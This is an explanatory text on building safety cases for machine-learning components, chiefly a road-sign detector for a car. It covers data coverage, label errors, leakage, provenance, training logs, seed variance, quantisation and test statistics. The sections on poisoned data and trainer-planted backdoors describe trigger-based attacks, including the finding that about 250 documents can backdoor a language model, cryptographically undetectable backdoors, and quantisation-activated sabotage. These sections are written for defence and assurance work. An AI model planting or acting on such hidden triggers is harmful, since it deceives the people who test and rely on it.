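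One check compares a data set with the population the system will serve. Researchers applied it to 75,836 recordings of air traffic radio. Women spoke in 25 per cent of the recordings but made up 4.9 per cent of pilots, controllers and maintenance technicians in the reference figures, so the data failed. Women spoke in 5.6 per cent of the pilots' recordings, close to the reference of about 5 per cent, but in 49.5 per cent of the controllers' recordings, against a reference of about 20 per cent. The researchers had no reference figures for accents, so they could not judge whether the data passed on accent. The result therefore depends on how finely the researchers divide the population and on whether reference figures exist. A system trained on data that fails the check is not necessarily unsafe, since extra recordings of women are unlikely to make it worse at understanding them.

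In a second trial, on data for a drone's collision-avoidance system, the researchers divided the distance to the other aircraft into four bands of risk. About 95 per cent of the 94 million samples were in the "safe" band and none were in the band for average risk. The researchers attributed this to their choice of bands, but declined to redraw them to fit the data because experts should define the categories. Similarly, if the stop-sign team defines "high" fog after looking at its images, it can always choose a definition that gives it enough examples. The researchers stress that these trials are meant to demonstrate a method, not to assess the data sets.

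They concluded for EASA that data quality management is at "a low degree of maturity" and that nobody should rely on a single method. They recommend checking the data before training, against the operational design domain, and after training, using the model's errors to find weak spots in the data. They also point out that measuring either property objectively requires knowing the true extent and distribution of the conditions, a difficulty that better tools won't remove. For example, nobody has counted how many British stop signs are half hidden by leaves. A team could drive randomly chosen routes and record what it meets, but this would give good estimates only for common conditions and poor ones for the rare conditions that matter most here.

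### Label errors

DR3 requires each box to contain the entire stop sign but sets no upper limit on the size of the box, so a box around the whole frame would comply. The team's evidence for DR3 is that it trained its labelling staff, with an emphasis on partly obscured vehicles, and inspected a random sample of boxes. Evidence about vehicles doesn't show that staff know how to label a stop sign behind a branch, where they have to guess the position of a hidden edge.

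Small, consistent habits in annotation can cause large errors in estimated distance. In an image 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree horizontal field of view, a 75-centimetre sign at 80 metres is about 16 pixels wide. If annotators always leave one pixel of margin on each side, their boxes still satisfy DR3. But if the network learns to do the same, a car that judges distance from apparent size will place the sign about nine metres too close, and the requirement allows an error of only 1.2 metres.

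The usual check is an audit, in which someone independent relabels a random sample and counts the errors. Suppose the auditor checks 3,000 labels and finds no errors. If the true error rate were p, the probability of this would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting it equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001,

so the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 0.1 per cent. As a rule of thumb, no errors in n samples bounds the rate near 3/n. In a set of 172,800 images, a rate of 0.1 per cent still allows 173 wrong labels.

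Whether 173 wrong labels are dangerous depends on where they are. If tired annotators missed signs at random, each missed sign resembles many that are correctly labelled. When 99 of 100 similar signs have a label, a model minimises its average loss by reporting a sign with about 99 per cent confidence, so the errors do little harm. More data will dilute the errors further.

Systematic labelling errors follow a rule. For example, if the labelling instructions lead staff to skip signs that are more than half hidden, every unlabelled sign of that kind trains the network to ignore them, and more data labelled the same way reinforces the error. The verification data will probably have the same fault if it is labelled under the same instructions, and a detector that correctly finds such a sign will then be marked as making a false detection.

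An audit of the whole set can easily miss such errors. If all 100 images of one combination have wrong labels and the other 172,700 are right, a random sample of 3,000 will contain none of the wrong ones about 17 per cent of the time. Otherwise it will typically contain one or two, which look like ordinary slips. The team should therefore also sample within each difficult condition. If severely damaged signs make up 1 per cent of the images, a random sample of 3,000 will include only about 30 of them, and finding no errors among those 30 still allows an error rate of up to 10 per cent for such signs. The auditor must also check labels against the safety requirement rather than the annotators' instructions, because following those instructions would repeat the annotators' mistakes.

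Software can help find suspect labels. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this on traffic signs with a technique called confident learning. It compares each label with the prediction of a model that was not trained on that image, and flags the label if the model confidently predicts a different one. A person then checks the flagged labels. This works well for scattered errors but badly for systematic ones, because a model trained on the same faulty labels will reproduce the errors.

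The best-known measurements of label errors in public data date from 2021, when Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used confident learning and human checkers on the test sets of ten popular collections of images, text and audio. They estimated that at least 3.3 per cent of the labels were wrong on average, and at least 6 per cent in the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. These labels were for whole items rather than boxes, and were not made for safety work. But 3.3 per cent is 33 times the bound from the audit above, so a team that reuses public data has to do its own audit.

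### Equal numbers and sufficient numbers

Paterson and colleagues define balance as having enough samples of each class to meet the safety requirements. DR4 instead requires equal numbers of samples in each class, which is easier to check but less useful. Missing a stop sign is more dangerous than missing a deer warning, and some signs are harder to tell apart than others, so equal numbers have no particular connection with safety.

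In response to DR4, the team merged several wildlife warnings that had too few images into one class, which raised the count without adding data. This may be acceptable if the car should respond to all of these signs in the same way, which the safety case would have to state. But a merged class with 990 deer signs and 10 toad signs has the right total, and the detector would still be unlikely to recognise a toad sign. The team also had too many images of speed-limit signs and discarded some. If it discarded them at random, it may have lost some of its few images of speed-limit signs in fog.

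Balancing the sign classes also leaves out images without signs. To avoid false reports, the detector needs frames of red advertising boards, brake lights and empty junctions, which DR4 does not mention. If half the training images contain a stop sign but only one frame in a hundred on the road does, the network will tend to report stop signs too readily. This is the conflict between coverage and representativeness that the MLEAP researchers describe. Developers who know the real proportion can correct for the difference by raising the confidence threshold.

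### Keeping the data sets apart

Jöckel and colleagues require test data to be representative, correctly labelled and unseen during development. AMLAS requires verification data to be withheld from the developers. Leakage is any route by which information about those data still reaches the model.

In video, leakage between the development and verification data most often comes from splitting the frames carelessly. Suppose the team assigns 80 per cent of all its frames at random to development. A car passing one sign records about 179 frames of it, and the chance that none of them ends up in the development data is 0.2¹⁷⁹, which is effectively zero. Every sign in the verification data will then have near-copies in the development data, and a network that has memorised particular signs and their surroundings will score well. The team should split by location, so that all frames of one junction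 go to the same set. It should also split before making any synthetic variants, because otherwise a dry frame may be in one set and its rainy copy in the other.

Test data can also leak into training through reused weights. The detector starts from a network built for trucks. If that network's developers trained it on the same public German images that the car's team uses for testing, the detector has in effect been trained on some of its test data, however carefully the car's team divided its files. Only a record of the truck network's training data can rule this out.

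Leakage can also happen through people. If the verifiers report that the model misses signs in fog at four named junctions, the developers will fix the model's performance at those junctions. The images are then no longer an independent check, so the verifiers need new ones. Verifiers can slow this leakage by reporting only the type of failure, although developers will understandably ask for the images.

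### Records of origin

A provenance record shows where each image came from and what happened to it afterwards. For the stop-sign images, it would include the camera, the place and time, the annotator, the version of the labelling instructions, every later alteration, and a cryptographic hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file). AMLAS calls for a data generation log that explains how the team collected, processed and added to its data. The MLEAP report lists similar requirements for aviation, including knowing the origin of data, tracing them through every operation, and protecting them from corruption.

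The other checks depend on these records. A team can't split frames by junction without knowing which junction each frame shows, or trace a systematic labelling error without knowing which labellers followed which instructions. If one camera turns out to have been faulty for a month, the team can find its images from that month, remove them and retrain. But the records only establish an image's history, so a fully documented image may still have the wrong label.

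### Poisoned data

The faults described so far arise by accident. In data poisoning, an attacker alters or adds training examples to make the model misbehave. A backdoor is a form of poisoning in which the misbehaviour appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. For example, an attacker might add images of stop signs with a small yellow square on them and label them as speed-limit signs. The detector would behave normally until someone stuck a yellow square on a real stop sign.

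Ordinary testing is very unlikely to reveal a backdoor, because testers would have to guess the trigger. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025), which uses an image generator to create triggers that look natural on a road, notes that a backdoored model performs as well as before on clean validation data.

An attacker needs only a small number of training documents to plant a backdoor in a language model, so that a trigger phrase sets off behaviour the attacker chose. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase, to test whether the models would learn to do the same. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even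 though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. In further experiments, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) reports that attack success rises sharply once about 0.2 per cent of the training images are poisoned, both on a standard set of German traffic signs and on a set of everyday objects. In a collection of 172,800 images, that would be about 350. This result does not show whether the share or the number of poisoned images matters, because that would require varying the size of the data set, as Souly and colleagues did for text. Their figure of 250 poisoned documents should not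 be assumed to hold in every setting, either. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) analyses a simplified mathematical model of poisoning and derives scaling exponents that differ between regimes. Still, the results make it unwise to accept unverified images just because they make up only a fraction of a per cent of the total.

A label audit gives some protection against crude attacks. If 250 of 172,800 images have visibly wrong labels, a sample of 3,000 will include at least one of them about 99 per cent of the time, though the auditor may mistake it for an accidental error. A sample of the same size from the full collection of 8.64 million images would include one of the 250 only about 8 per cent of the time. No audit by eye will catch subtler attacks. *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) examines barely visible changes to sign images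 and points out that nobody can inspect every image by hand. It proposes a small neural network to separate poisoned images from clean ones. Such a network learns from known attacks and may miss a new one. The safety case would also need evidence about this second learned component.

Filters that remove unusual examples can also miss poisoned data. One construction in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* keeps the poisoned examples within the limit beyond which the training method cuts off extreme values, so the cutoff does not affect them. *FIGhost* (2025) describes an attack that uses fluorescent ink on real signs as a trigger, which the attacker can activate at a chosen time. It reports that several defences were tested against the attack and were ineffective.

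Provenance controls work earlier, by limiting who can add or change images. If the team records its own images, stores their hashes and requires two people to approve each label change, an outsider cannot add 250 images by uploading them to a public website. The limit on each supplier should be a number of images rather than a percentage, since 1 per cent of 8.64 million images is 86,400. Controlled recording also provides a small set of trusted images, which the statistical test in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* needs for comparison.

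Certified defences offer a mathematical guarantee against a limited amount of data poisoning. In Deep Partition Aggregation (Levine and Feizi, 2021), developers divide the training images into k parts by a fixed rule, train one model on each part, and use the answer that gets the most votes from the models. An added image enters only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If the winning answer leads the runner-up by more than 2m votes, adding m images could not have changed it, whatever the images contained.

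To withstand 250 added images, the lead must exceed 500 votes, so the team needs at least 501 models even if they all agree. Each would be trained on about 345 of the 172,800 images, far too few to cover 1,728 combinations of conditions, and the car would have to run all 501 on every frame. The guarantee also applies only to models that choose one answer per image, so a detector that outputs a list of boxes needs a more complicated method. It does not show that the winning answer is correct. Certified defences can currently support a claim about a handful of poisoned images in a simple classifier, but they provide little evidence about a detector in a car.

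Several attacks remain possible however well the team protects its own files. An annotator with authorised access can mislabel a few hundred signs over a year. Someone who knows the recording route could put small marks on real speed-limit signs. The images and their labels would be genuine, but the network might still learn to associate the mark with a speed limit. The weights from the truck may carry a backdoor from images that the car's team has never seen. Inspecting the data will also not reveal a backdoor that whoever trains the model adds later.

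## Evidence about the training procedure

Developers can produce many different detectors from the same images. The training procedure includes their choice of architecture, loss function, optimiser, random seeds, software versions and dozens of settings, as well as their decisions about what to try after each attempt. Ordinary tests often don't reveal the differences between the resulting detectors.

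### The development log

AMLAS requires developers to keep a model development log, in which they write down each decision and the reason for it. In its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, EASA gives a longer list of what applicants should document. The paper is guidance in preparation for formal rules, and EASA (2026) has since put a proposed third issue out for comment. A reviewer needs at least these entries:

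| Item | What the log should contain |
|---|---|
| Model type | The architecture, the alternatives, and known weaknesses |
| Loss function | The formula, and how it relates to the safety metrics |
| Optimiser and settings | Step size, its schedule, batch size, and how the developers chose them |
| Seeds | The starting value of every random number generator, and who picked it |
| Software and hardware | Exact versions of libraries, drivers and processors |
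| Stopping rule | The condition that ends training, and the data used to check it |
| Candidates | Every model trained, with its training curves, its scores and the reason for rejecting it |
| Final choice | Why the developers preferred this model to the others that passed |

AMLAS then uses the log in an argument whose top claim is that the development of the model is sufficient. Results on the internal test data support one half of this claim. The other half concerns the development approach, and Paterson and colleagues divide it into three claims, that the type of model, its parameters and the development process are each appropriate for meeting the ML safety requirements. The log is the evidence for these three claims.

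Paterson and colleagues choose YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, for the stop-sign detector because other developers have used it successfully in autonomous driving. They also blend pairs of training images (mix-up) and vary the step size during training. They log the improvement from each technique.

These are reasons to expect a good detector, but they don't connect the choices to the safety requirements. Developers commonly shrink images to 640 pixels across before giving them to YOLO, which would reduce a stop sign at 80 metres from about 16 pixels wide to about 5. An entry that supports the claim about model type should explain why the detector can still find a sign that small, and past success in driving doesn't explain it.

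The log should also include the developers' reasons for choosing the loss function. The optimiser reduces the number of missed signs only indirectly, by lowering the loss, so the developers should record why they expect a lower loss to mean fewer misses at the distances that matter.

Many candidate models will pass the internal test. Paterson and colleagues suggest plotting missed signs against false reports and choosing a Pareto-optimal model, one that no other candidate beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. Several models usually qualify. For example, one detector might miss 4 per cent of signs and give false reports in 0.2 per cent of frames, while another misses 2 per cent and gives false reports in 0.8 per cent. Both are within the limits, and neither is better on both measures. Somebody has to judge which error is worse for this car, and the log should contain that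 judgement.

### Equal scores, different models

A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, measured how large the differences can be. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed. They also took 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier already trained on another collection, and trained them further on ImageNet, varying only the seed and the initialisation of this second round. They then tested every copy on ordinary ImageNet images and on altered versions of them. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

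| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |

The copies score almost the same on ordinary images, but the spread in scores between copies of ResNet-50 is more than 20 times as large on pixelated images. Scores on ordinary images were also little help in predicting which copies would cope best, since every correlation the researchers calculated between the two kinds of score was compatible with zero.

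A medical experiment in the same paper more closely resembles the German camera problem. The researchers trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina, and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' scores varied more on these images than on the standard test set. The researchers also compared calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches the true frequency of disease. Two copies had nearly identical calibration on all four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

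Pixelation cut the average accuracy of ResNet-50 from 76 to 20 per cent, a much larger change than any difference between copies trained with different seeds. Likewise, for a team that never tests in fog, fog is a greater risk than an unlucky seed. But the variation between copies means that a test result applies only to the weights tested. If the team tests a detector in fog and then retrains it with a new seed, the fog result no longer applies, even if the new detector has the same overall score.

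Later work finds that evidence that looks firmer than a test score also varies between seeds. Certified local robustness is a proof that small changes to an example cannot change the model's answer. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that the share of examples with such a proof varies strongly between seeds. For models trained on handwritten digits, seeds that did well on one test set also did well on another, with correlations of at least 96.6 per cent. For models that detect frost in images of Mars, the correlation was weak, so the seed with the best certified robustness on one test set may be no better than others on new images. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that variation between seeds also means developers need more evidence to claim that one medical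 imaging model is better than another.

A team can measure how much training runs vary by training models with different random seeds, but ten runs give only a rough estimate. If all ten detectors pass in fog, the team can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 26 per cent of runs would fail, because 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. The extra models can also reveal errors without labelled data, because if two of them disagree about whether a frame contains a stop sign, at least one is wrong. Running all ten over thousands of hours of unlabelled video would show where the training data did not determine the answer. Agreement is weaker evidence that the detectors are right, because all ten may have learned the same wrong rule.

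### Backdoors planted by the trainer

The variation discussed so far has been accidental, but a car maker that buys its detector from a supplier also has to consider a dishonest trainer, who can plant a backdoor without poisoned images. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a trainer who delivers a model and keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can compute a slight change to any input that makes the model give a different answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program without the key can distinguish the model from an honestly trained one. As is usual in cryptography, a program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem.

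Their first construction works on any model. The trainer adds a small circuit that treats some of the least significant bits of the input as a digital signature on the rest, and changes the output if the signature is valid. A tester who can only run the model cannot feasibly find an input on which the altered model and the original differ, because that would require forging a signature. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, which online banking already depends on. The proof does not cover an auditor who can read the weights and might notice the circuit.

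The second construction is undetectable even to an auditor who has the architecture, the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. It applies to random Fourier features, a simple learning method that draws random vectors, computes a wave-like feature from each, and trains only a weighted sum of the features. The attacker runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data but draws the vectors from a distribution with a hidden direction in it. A small shift of the input along that direction reverses nearly all the features, and therefore the answer. To tell these vectors from properly drawn ones, an auditor would have to solve the Continuous Learning With Errors problem, which is as hard as certain lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be intractable. A similar construction for networks with one hidden layer relies instead on the hardness of finding a planted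 clique in a random graph.

Neither result fully applies to a stop-sign detector. The stronger proof covers only shallow models, which excludes deep detectors such as YOLO. The signature construction covers deep networks, but to use it an attacker must set exact low-order bits in the camera image. That would require access to the car's video feed and can't be done with a sticker on a sign. The theorems still rule out the general claim, which might otherwise be used in a safety case, that a thorough enough examination of finished weights will always expose a backdoor.

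*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that the attacker loses this advantage if the secret rule enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. The attacker can install the rule only if ordinary training can learn it from those labels, and a defender with as many labelled examples of the trigger could then learn it by rerunning the same training. Experiments on four language models found no backdoor that was both effective and impossible to reconstruct. However, the defender may have no way of getting the labelled examples before an attack. The result also doesn't cover backdoors that enter through the random numbers or direct changes to the weights, which are the routes used in the 2022 proofs. Someone assessing a supplier therefore has most reason to worry about what happens during training.

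Another response is to remove the backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, start with a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To add x and y safely, the user picks a random u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it to add the two results. The user repeats this with fresh values of u and takes the most common answer. Corrupting one particular sum doesn't help an attacker, because the program never receives that sum directly. The method also works for learned models if the correct answers are close to a suitably simple function, such as a linear one. It doesn't yet help with road signs, because there is no known way to split a photograph of a junction into random photographs whose labels add up to the right answer.

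A customer could train the delivered model a little further to try to disrupt the backdoor, but the 2022 paper proves that its signature-based backdoors can survive this. Adding random noise to each input can work if the customer knows how large the attacker's changes will be, but an attacker who knows about the noise can make larger changes.

### Repeating and recording a run

If the finished model doesn't provide enough evidence, a customer can try to check the training itself. The most direct check is to repeat the run from the log and compare the resulting weights with the delivered ones.

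Repeated training runs usually produce different weights even when the developers change nothing on purpose. Random seeds control the initial weights, the order of the images and any random alterations to them, so fixing the seeds removes that variation. The hardware introduces further variation because it rounds after every addition, so the result can depend on the order of the additions. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary from run to run, and the resulting small differences grow over many training steps.

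Developers can force a fixed order, but this can slow training considerably. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *Randomness in Neural Network Training* that deterministic training added up to 746 per cent to the running time on one type of processor and up to 196 per cent on another. For many networks the overhead was much smaller. It might be worth training a small detector this way at least once, for the version that goes into the car.

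EASA asks for evidence that the training process is reproducible and for an analysis of how stable the learning algorithm is. The analysis should cover fluctuations in the training data, such as replaced examples and labelling errors, and may also consider random initialisation, the optimisation method and the tuning of settings. Stability analysis is a more useful test of quality than checking that a repeated run gives identical weights, since a poor procedure can be perfectly repeatable. An identical repeat shows that the logged code, data and seeds produce the delivered weights, and requiring an exact match prevents a dishonest developer from passing off tampering as acceptable variation between runs.

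Repeating a run on a different kind of processor is harder still. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) propose that the trainer compute at higher precision than needed, round at set points, and log the close rounding decisions so that an auditor with different hardware can reproduce them. Another approach is to record the run as it happens. The Atlas framework (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) uses trusted hardware and tamper-evident logs to document which data and software went into a model. Such records are difficult to alter afterwards, but they don't show that the training was done well, and the customer has to trust the hardware's maker.

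Even an exact repeat of the training can miss the second construction of the 2022 paper, because the trainer tampers with the random numbers in a way that leaves them looking random. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that the customer must supply the randomness, get proof that the trainer sampled it correctly, or have several parties generate it jointly. For the stop-sign detector, the supplier could freeze its code and data, deposit hashes of both with the car maker, and only then receive the seeds. This takes almost no extra work, whereas proving mathematically that the computation followed the agreed algorithm takes far more computation than the training itself. All of these checks assume that the customer knows which algorithm the trainer should run. A car maker that hires a supplier for its expertise lets the supplier choose the algorithm, and the 2022 paper leaves this harder case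 open.

### The best of two hundred candidates

The log's list of candidates matters because choosing the best score inflates it. Suppose a team trains 200 detectors that all have a true recall of 0.94, just short of a required 0.95, and tests each on 1,000 signs. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of

√(0.94 × 0.06 / 1000) ≈ 0.0075.

If the scores are independent, each detector has about a 10 per cent chance of scoring 0.95 or more, so about 20 of the 200 will pass. The best will score around 0.96, but on a new set of signs it will most likely score about 0.94 and fail. In practice the best score is inflated by less than this, because detectors trained on the same data tend to miss the same signs. But the team may also have saved 50 versions of each detector during training and kept the one with the best score, which would make 10,000 comparisons instead of 200.

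A reader who knows the number of candidates can correct for it. For k candidates that the team fixed before testing them on n independent signs, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that

true recall ≥ measured recall − √(ln(k/δ) / 2n)

for all of them at once. With k = 200, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.064, so not even a perfect score would establish a recall of 0.95. To bring the margin down to 0.01, the team needs about 41,000 signs for 200 candidates and 15,000 for a single one. Sharper formulas give smaller numbers. The inequality doesn't cover a team that studies its test errors and designs the next candidate to fix them, which is what developers normally do. That is why AMLAS keeps the verification data away from the developers. EASA warns that going back to change the data or settings after a disappointing verification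 may make a new test set necessary.

The inequality is a simple case of a generalisation bound, a guarantee about how far performance on future inputs can differ from measured performance. EASA makes such bounds one of its objectives. The best-known kind needs no test data. It uses the training error and the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d, a measure of how many different functions the model family can represent. In the form that EASA quotes, for n training examples, the gap is less than

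√((d · log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n).

For a network with millions of weights, d might be ten million. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.05 would then take about 35 billion independent images. In a joint 2020 study, EASA and Daedalean, a company developing neural networks for aircraft, also concluded that for large models these bounds are often too loose to use without an unreasonable amount of training data. EASA expects that sharper bounds may become available, but for now it accepts bounds from the testing phase, which don't depend on the size of the model but need a large test set.

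These bounds assume that the examples come from the same distribution as the inputs in service. They give a valid margin on average error, but a bound derived from images of German junctions does not apply to British ones. A large, untouched verification set gives a safety case stronger evidence than any theorem about the training data, and the log is kept as evidence that the set was untouched.

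### Pretrained weights

Developers rarely start from random weights. The stop-sign detector starts from a truck network whose owner is known and might provide a training log. Many developers start from public weights whose training data and history nobody will disclose, which leaves several claims in the safety case unsupported. The team can't show that the original data excluded its test images or that nobody poisoned that data. It also can't say how many candidates the weights were selected from. Because backdoors can survive further training, the team can't assume that training on its own images has removed any that were present.

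The random seed used in the original training also affects how an adapted model behaves. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT, a language model, from scratch with different seeds, and then adapted each to new tasks with 20 different seeds. How far the adapted models relied on gender stereotypes depended on both seeds. A team that varies only the adaptation seed will therefore underestimate how much the models can differ.

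For a ready-made model used without further training, EASA drops the requirement to specify the learning process in advance and accepts the supplier's documentation in place of objectives such as recording the training results and analysing stability. If the documentation is inadequate, those objectives apply in full. The applicant must also compare the old and new operating conditions, analyse whether the model's functions suit the new task, and build its own test data. If the applicant trains the model further, all the learning objectives apply to the new training.

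Some other evidence is a good substitute for evidence about how a bought model was trained. Independent test data are as informative about a bought model as about one developed in-house, provided the supplier never had them. Some requirements from conventional software are harder to apply. EASA wants unused functions deactivated, and a team can ignore a detector's outputs for sheep and aeroplanes. But the weights behind those outputs also help detect stop signs, so the team can't remove them without affecting stop-sign detection.

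Paterson and colleagues justify reusing the truck's weights by arguing that the scenes are similar, so training will be faster without compromising safety. This supports a claim about training time and perhaps accuracy, but it doesn't address the truck's training data. The car's team could measure what the reused weights contribute by training one detector from random weights for comparison. A gain of two points of recall in fog would be a safety reason to accept the weights' incomplete history, but saving only a week of computing seems too small a benefit to justify the extra doubt in the safety case.

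### From the trained model to the car

After a model passes its tests on the developers' computers, it still has to be converted to run on the car's computer. Conversion starts by removing the parts needed only for training and translating the model into a format that the car's hardware can read. Pruning then deletes weights that seem to matter little, and quantisation stores the remaining weights with fewer digits. Finally, a compiler turns the model into instructions for the processor, often rearranging the arithmetic to make it faster.

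Quantisation changes nearly every weight. With 8 bits for weights between −1 and 1, the available values are about 0.0079 apart, so a weight of −0.0131 is rounded to −0.0157, a change of 20 per cent. Across millions of weights most of these errors cancel, but they are not guaranteed to cancel for any particular input, such as an image of a half-hidden sign at dusk.

EASA separates changes to a model that may affect its behaviour from those that should not. Developers must assess the first kind, which includes pruning and quantisation, as part of training, so that later checks apply to the altered model. The second kind may wait until implementation if the applicant confirms that the outputs stay within a stated tolerance. It includes faster multiplication methods and the choice of fixed-point arithmetic, although fixed-point arithmetic can round as severely as quantisation does. The development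 process that EASA (2021) published with Daedalean is W-shaped for this reason, with one verification of the trained model and another after implementation.

Comparing overall scores is a poor way to show that two models are equivalent. If the trained and the deployed detector each find 2,850 of 3,000 signs, both have a recall of 95 per cent, yet the deployed one may miss 150 signs that the other found. Testers should run both on the same frames and compare the outputs one by one. Small numerical differences matter most near the confidence threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a stop sign whose score drops from 0.51 to 0.49 is no longer detected. If no score changes by more than 0.01 on any test frame, only detections with scores between 0.49 and 0.51 can appear or disappear, and the team can count them. This result applies only to the frames tested. For other inputs, EASA expects that showing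 that the model's properties are preserved will need special methods, such as formal methods.

The simplest solution is to repeat the whole verification on the car's own hardware. EASA then no longer asks for a separate analysis of the differences between the two platforms. Equivalence still matters for any evidence that the team can't easily regenerate there, such as a proof about the original weights. Testing the deployed model also guards against sabotage. Hong, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2021) showed that an attacker can train a network to behave normally at full precision and misbehave only after quantisation. However, existing aviation guidance doesn't account for graphics processors, whose internal timing can vary from run to run.

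### Process evidence and product evidence

It is disputed whether any of this predicts safety. The case for process evidence starts from the limits of testing. A limit of 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, like the one in the lane-keeping study, would take about 300 million failure-free hours to confirm at 95 per cent confidence. No developer can drive that long before approval, so some of the confidence has to come from other evidence. In aviation, some of it has long come from a disciplined development process.

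Critics can answer that the log doesn't fill the gap either, because there is no accepted figure for how much a well-kept log lowers a detector's failure rate. In addition, the people who write development logs want approval, and a similar worry seems to be behind the FAA's complaint about the draft aviation standard. The results of D'Amour and colleagues also support the critics, because their 50 copies of ResNet-50 were trained by the same process and still behaved differently. The researchers conclude that developers need to test explicitly for each required behaviour that ordinary test scores don't guarantee.

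Evidence about the training procedure is most defensible when it is used to judge other evidence. A recall of 0.96 is weaker evidence if the model was the best of 200 candidates than if it was the only one, and reviewers can tell which only from the training log. A fog test result no longer counts as evidence if the developers retrained the model afterwards. Reviewers can use log entries like these to reject a test result without needing a theory of how good development practices produce safe models.

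A training log is stronger evidence about a model's safety if repeating the procedure produces models that behave similarly. A team building a road-sign detector for a car can measure this by training it twenty times with different random seeds. If all twenty detectors miss the same few signs in fog, a description of the procedure helps predict how the next detector will behave. If they miss different signs, the safety case for the car has to rest on tests of the exact weights the car will use.

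## Testing the trained model

Stage 5 of AMLAS is an independent check of the model that the developers have chosen and declared fit for release. Verifiers run that model, with its weights unchanged, on the verification data. The strength of this evidence depends mainly on how the verifiers chose the images and how many of those images are separate tests.

### Verification data

The verifiers can be a separate team in the same company or an outside firm, as long as they, rather than the developers, collect and hold the verification data. Separate collection prevents leakage. It can also expose gaps in the training data, because a team that forgot about snow when gathering training images will probably forget it again when gathering test images.

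Paterson and colleagues want verification data to be accurate and relevant, but not necessarily balanced or complete. They expect it to overrepresent difficult but realistic cases, gathered with "an adversarial mindset". For the stop sign, they add images from the extremes of each range of conditions, and combinations of conditions that experts know are hard for human drivers or earlier self-driving systems. They also increase the fog in images until mean average precision drops below 0.90, which happens at a fog level of 0.5 in their illustrative plot. The fog level is a setting in a model of fog, so someone still has to work out the corresponding visibility in metres.

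A collection like this is good for finding faults, but its score doesn't estimate the failure rate on the road. Suppose half the images show fog, and the detector misses 8 per cent of the signs in fog and 0.1 per cent of the others. It then misses about 4 per cent of the signs in the collection. If only one encounter in a hundred on the road happens in fog, it misses 0.01 × 8% + 0.99 × 0.1%, or about 0.18 per cent, of the signs there. The score can also understate the failure rate, because experts choose the cases they expect to be hard and may leave out the ones that confuse the network.

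To support a claimed rate, verifiers need images sampled from expected use, for instance images taken on randomly chosen routes at random times. Most of these will be easy, and developers will learn little from them. The verification set in the worked example also includes hard cases, so the combined score is hard to interpret unless the verifiers score the two groups separately or know how common each condition is.

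### Tests without a failure

Let one test be one encounter with a stop sign, drawn at random from expected use, and let p be the probability that the detector fails it. If the tests are independent, the probability of passing n of them in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The verifiers want to show that p is below some limit p₀. A detector at or above the limit would pass all n tests with a probability of at most (1 − p₀)ⁿ, so for 95 per cent confidence they need

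(1 − p₀)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p₀).

For a limit of 1 in 10,000, this gives 29,956 tests without a failure. For the limit of 1 in 5,000 signs derived earlier for the whole car, it gives 14,978 tests, or about 300,000 miles of driving at 50 signs per 1,000 miles.

The 95 per cent figure means that a detector with an unacceptable failure rate would pass at most 5 per cent of the time. It is not the probability that the detector is good enough. A detector whose true failure rate is half the limit has only a 22 per cent chance of passing all 29,956 tests, and one whose rate is a tenth of the limit still has about a one in four chance of failing at least one. A model therefore needs a failure rate well below the limit to be likely to pass.

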